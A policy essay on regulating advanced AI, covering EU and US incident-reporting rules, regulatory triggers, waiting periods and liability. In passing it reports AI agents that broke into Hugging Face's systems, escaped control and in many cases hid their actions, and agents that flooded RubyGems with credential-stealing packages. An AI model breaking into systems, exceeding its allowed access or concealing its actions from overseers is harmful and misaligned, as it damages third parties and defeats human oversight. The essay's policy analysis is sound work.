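The EU's duty to report incidents has a different flaw. The AI Act distinguishes between a model, essentially a set of weights, and a system, a particular setup that uses the model. The European Commission's draft reporting guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explains that Article 73 covers serious incidents with high-risk systems, while Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

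Both duties depend on the meaning of "serious incident", which the Act defines only for systems. In the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

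LawAI traces this mismatch to the Act's drafting history. Legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into computers without physically damaging anything. LawAI thinks that only "serious harm to property" could plausibly apply to the attack, and that "property" in this context appears to mean physical objects. A literal reading would therefore not require a report. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice address this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither document binds the courts, although the Commission is the only body that enforces these rules.

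OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software package registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason. Even for the Hugging Face attack, it was easier to argue that the Act applied because the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If only the internal research model had been involved, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

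The three state laws apply to models, but their threshold is so high that they would not cover many of the same events. Three of their four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

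Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face attack met all of these conditions, but the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigation later found that many had, which strengthens the case that the attack met the deception condition. The catastrophic risk condition is still hard to establish, because the attack injured nobody and how much it raised the chance of a disaster is debatable. LawAI also concluded that the attack probably did not qualify.

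Even if an incident did qualify, the company would not have to disclose much. Under SB 53, a report needs to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A regulator might not learn how the agents escaped or whether the developer had fixed the weakness. California's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include losses of control like the one at OpenAI.

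## What the restriction would imply for the scope of regulation

Lawmakers who want to prevent an AI apocalypse have to decide which systems to regulate. The right scope depends on whether self-optimization is necessary for such an outcome, is one of several contributing causes, or makes no difference.

If apocalyptic risk requires self-optimization, rules against that risk need to cover only systems that change themselves and the laboratories where AI does AI research. Released fixed-weight models would stay under ordinary product, sector and criminal law. A hospital would still answer for a bad diagnosis it made with a chatbot, and a thief who used an agent to empty bank accounts would still go to prison. For example, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational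 extinction risk'*).

Rules limited to self-optimizing systems would still be demanding, because inspectors would have to enter laboratories and examine models before their release. If weak recursion counts as self-optimization, the rules would also cover the daily work of the largest AI companies.

If self-optimization makes no difference to the risk, lawmakers should look at what a system can do, what it has access to and how many copies are running. Access and scale can change while the model stays the same, so a law might require a new risk assessment when a company gives an agent its bank passwords or runs far more copies of it.

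If self-optimization is a contributing cause, both kinds of rule are appropriate. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on international development, argues for both in the Mail & Guardian. He wants capability tests and independent audits before companies deploy high-impact systems, and a ban on recursive self-improvement until people can reliably limit the computing resources and autonomy it would require.

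### Four cases and three triggers

An adaptiveness trigger applies a rule to a system if its weights change during use. A capability trigger applies above some level of computing power or performance, and a use trigger applies to listed purposes, such as medicine. The table shows only how well each trigger would help prevent an apocalyptic outcome. A system may still need regulating for other reasons.

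| Case | Adaptiveness trigger | Capability trigger | Use trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked hospital triage model | Rightly leaves it out | Rightly leaves it out | Wrongly catches it |
| Continually retrained spam filter | Wrongly catches it, if the retraining counts as part of the system | Rightly leaves it out | Rightly leaves it out |
| Fixed-weight frontier agent sold to the public | Misses it, unless the restriction is true | Catches it, wrongly if the restriction is true | Catches it only in listed uses |
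| Unreleased model that trains its successor | Misses it, because its own weights stay fixed | Catches it, if the rule applies before release | Misses it, unless AI research is a listed use |

The triage model, which ranks patients by urgency when they arrive at a hospital, could kill someone by putting a heart attack patient at the back of the queue. Health regulators therefore have good reason to test it, but rules about escaping human control would only add paperwork. A list of uses is imprecise even for ordinary safety. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that risk may vary far more within a field than between fields. A law could put software that decides who receives a benefit in the same "benefits adjudication" category as software that turns the scanned application form into text, though probably only the first can ruin an applicant.

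An adaptiveness trigger could make spam filters less effective. If the rule required a 60-day wait after every change, a filter retrained daily would always be two months out of date, and spammers would only have to change their wording more often than that to evade it.

People who accept the restriction and people who reject it disagree about frontier agents. A rule triggered by how a system is used would cover an agent employed by a bank but not the same agent managing a hobbyist's servers, though it could break into other networks equally well from either place. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever use the developer intended, and therefore calls for duties that begin during development.

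An adaptiveness trigger would miss the unreleased model even if the restriction is true, because building a successor is one way AI could improve itself. Lawmakers could add successor-building to the definition, but they would then have to exclude the code-completion tools that nearly every programmer at an AI company uses. A capability trigger works better here if it covers internal use. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis of the risk that companies will use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight.

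#### Measuring capability

Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model will do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The EU uses almost the same figure to decide which developers must test their models and report incidents. The American bill would prohibit anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. A threshold that is reasonable for a reporting duty may be much too low for such a ban. Read literally, the bill would also stop a developer from retraining a covered model to remove a dangerous fault.

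OpenAI has suggested measuring performance instead. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 is roughly equivalent to choosing the next word from eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better.

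The measure has serious gaps. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also doesn't reflect what a model has access to, since a model predicts text equally well whether or not it has a company's passwords.

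### Freezing and retraining

A developer could easily avoid a law that covered only models whose weights change in use. It could keep a chatbot's weights fixed during the day, then train a replacement each night on that day's conversations. No version would change while in use, but the service would learn from its users almost as quickly as one that updated itself all day. A developer might also do this in good faith, because a frozen model gives testers something stable to examine.

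Comparing each version with the one before would not solve the problem. If every nightly version were 1% more capable than the last, no single update would look important, but the model's ability would double in 70 days.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) deals with this by changing the point of comparison. It would require a wait once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If "substantially" meant 20%, the developer in the example would have to stop and test on day 19. The proposal also sets a minimum level of capability, so the spam filter could keep retraining every night. It covers models used inside a company, but lawmakers could apply the same comparison to released models.

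To start a fixed waiting period, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. The auditor could later use the hash to check which version the developer was running, without holding a copy. During this period, initially 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for instance if the new version could counter a model already causing damage.

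The developer could continue training during the wait. annawang left training out of the rule because developers who had to stop each time might submit fewer versions for testing, and because advances in method would accumulate unused. A developer might still claim that its new model was not substantially better than the old one. The proposal penalizes developers who get this wrong, but the penalty would deter them only if they were likely to be caught, so the auditor would need to run its own tests.

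Companies could get around the other triggers too. A developer could stop training just below a computing threshold and improve the model's performance by using more computation when it runs. It could avoid a use trigger by selling a general assistant without advertising that it can read X-rays. But an adaptiveness rule is unusually easy to avoid, because a developer can comply with its wording and give up almost nothing.

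### Rules for harms that already exist

Tayyar Madabushi thinks it is premature to regulate AI to prevent an existential threat, and Mueller also rejects that threat as a basis for policy. If they are right about the technology, such rules would take regulators' time away from fraud, fake news and other harms that people already suffer. Their view is compatible with rules triggered by how a system is used, or with no new trigger.

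Timandra Harkness, writing in UnHerd (2026), recommends a similar policy, although she expects AI to become far more powerful. She wants laws for specific applications that make users accountable, and she wants governments to strengthen the infrastructure everyone depends on. A fire at a single electricity substation, which did not involve AI, shut Heathrow Airport. Sturdier power grids would be worth having whatever happens to AI, so this part of her case is strong. She also calls attempts to prevent self-improving AI futile, but she offers little argument for that, and better grids would not affect whether such attempts work.

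Narayanan and Kapoor develop the same idea into a general policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and keep functioning. They recommend measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, including incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. These measures are useful for both fixed-weight and self-improving systems.

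They oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing weights. The knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so they expect governments could enforce such limits only with increasingly draconian measures. Relying on a few suppliers also creates shared weaknesses. In the 2000s, one worm could infect a vast number of computers because so many ran Microsoft Windows.

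Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that lawmakers can simply compromise between their view and the fear of superintelligence, since the two imply opposite policies on open models. This makes it hard to adopt both kinds of rule, because a developer either publishes a model's weights or does not. The conflict matters less for testing, incident reports and the supervision of laboratories, where a government can add one duty without weakening another.

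### Rules for how companies develop AI

Dean Ball would ban only a narrower practice, letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws against it worldwide. He opposes banning weak recursion, because the same work could produce new medicines and materials and because companies rely on AI to make AI safer. He still supports oversight of the largest companies, including outside evaluators inside their development teams, audits of their safety practices, and disclosure of worrying incidents even when nobody was hurt.

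A law along Ball's lines would need a test of practical control, because a signature alone does not prove it. For instance, inspectors could ask whether the employee who approves the AI's proposals has ever rejected one.

Others want to stop recursive self-improvement much sooner. On 18 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute publicised a joint statement in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. The statement calls on people to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, who also signed, added that Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and push for binding laws that require its competitors to stop too.

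Aguirre wants a halt because people will lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI systems if they let those systems autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors. This is a fear of strong recursion, whereas METR found that people were still directing the work at Anthropic. Ball shares much of the fear but does not want a halt. Supporting a halt also requires believing that weak recursion will become strong recursion before anyone can intervene. The signs of growing autonomy that METR found make this more plausible but do not establish it.

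Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, however it arises. The Standard reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A fixed-weight model could meet that definition, so the bill's scope is broader than the restriction would allow. Companies would also need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that this would be hard to enforce, since regulators would have to determine when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

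Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, when Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, so the White House would probably resist the bill.

#### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that under the proposal, companies would assess the risks before training an advanced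 model or using it internally, and a government could block models it judged unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

This combines a capability trigger with a rule about self-improvement, so it fits the view that self-improvement is a contributing cause. OpenAI's proposal also has capability thresholds, but Diario TI points out that it relies on agreement between companies and does not specify who would check compliance. A company that gave up a lot by pausing would then have to trust its rivals to pause too.

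Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei says could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such waits might gain less time than the "extra year or two" he had written of. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Research continued during the wait with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

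The result depends on how well that model represents AI research, which nobody can yet check. Even if the result holds, 60 days of testing before an AI model starts work on its successor could reveal a fault that the successor would otherwise inherit. So the wait is easier to justify as time for testing than as a way to slow progress.

### Exempting a dangerous model or burdening a harmless one

Any trigger will sometimes exempt a dangerous model or burden a harmless one, and the two errors have very different costs. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 in which a court had to weigh a precaution against a loss. The court found a tugboat's operators negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The same reasoning gives a simple test for a safety rule.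 The rule is worth having if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *B*,

where *p* is the probability that the model would cause a disaster without the rule, *e* is the share of such disasters that the rule would prevent, *L* is the loss and *B* is the burden.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a frontier agent costs $50 million and prevents one disaster in ten, and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. Testing is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that the untested agent would cause a disaster, is above 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. If the rule instead cost $20 billion per model by delaying useful products, *p* would have to be above 0.2, or 1 in 5. A government can therefore justify cheap duties on weak evidence but needs strong evidence for expensive ones. Applying the same $50 million test to every spam filter would not be worthwhile, because *p* for a spam filter is practically zero.

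Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations that start from a probability of catastrophe, because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model for estimating that probability. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Both objections are strong against burdensome rules but weaker against rules that impose little burden, since people who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000 could all accept a test that is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 2,000.

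The calculation also fails if someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, because any probability above zero would then justify any regulatory burden. Using a large but finite disaster instead avoids this problem, but it leaves out extinction, which many people fear most.

Responsibility for misuse raises the same choice between errors. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm that other people cause, and they think AI companies should likewise be responsible for downstream harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every setting where customers will use it. A law could partly meet this objection by making developers responsible for testing dangerous abilities and the companies that use a model responsible for the access they give it. A hospital would then decide whether its agent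 may change prescriptions, and the developer would have to know whether the model can break into a network.

Some errors are also easier to correct than others. A legislature can repeal a testing requirement that proves unnecessary, although small companies that couldn't afford the test may already have closed. Nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. This is a good reason to demand more evidence of safety before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model than before it offers the same model on its own servers. The drawback is that independent researchers and defenders would wait longer for a model they could examine and adapt themselves.
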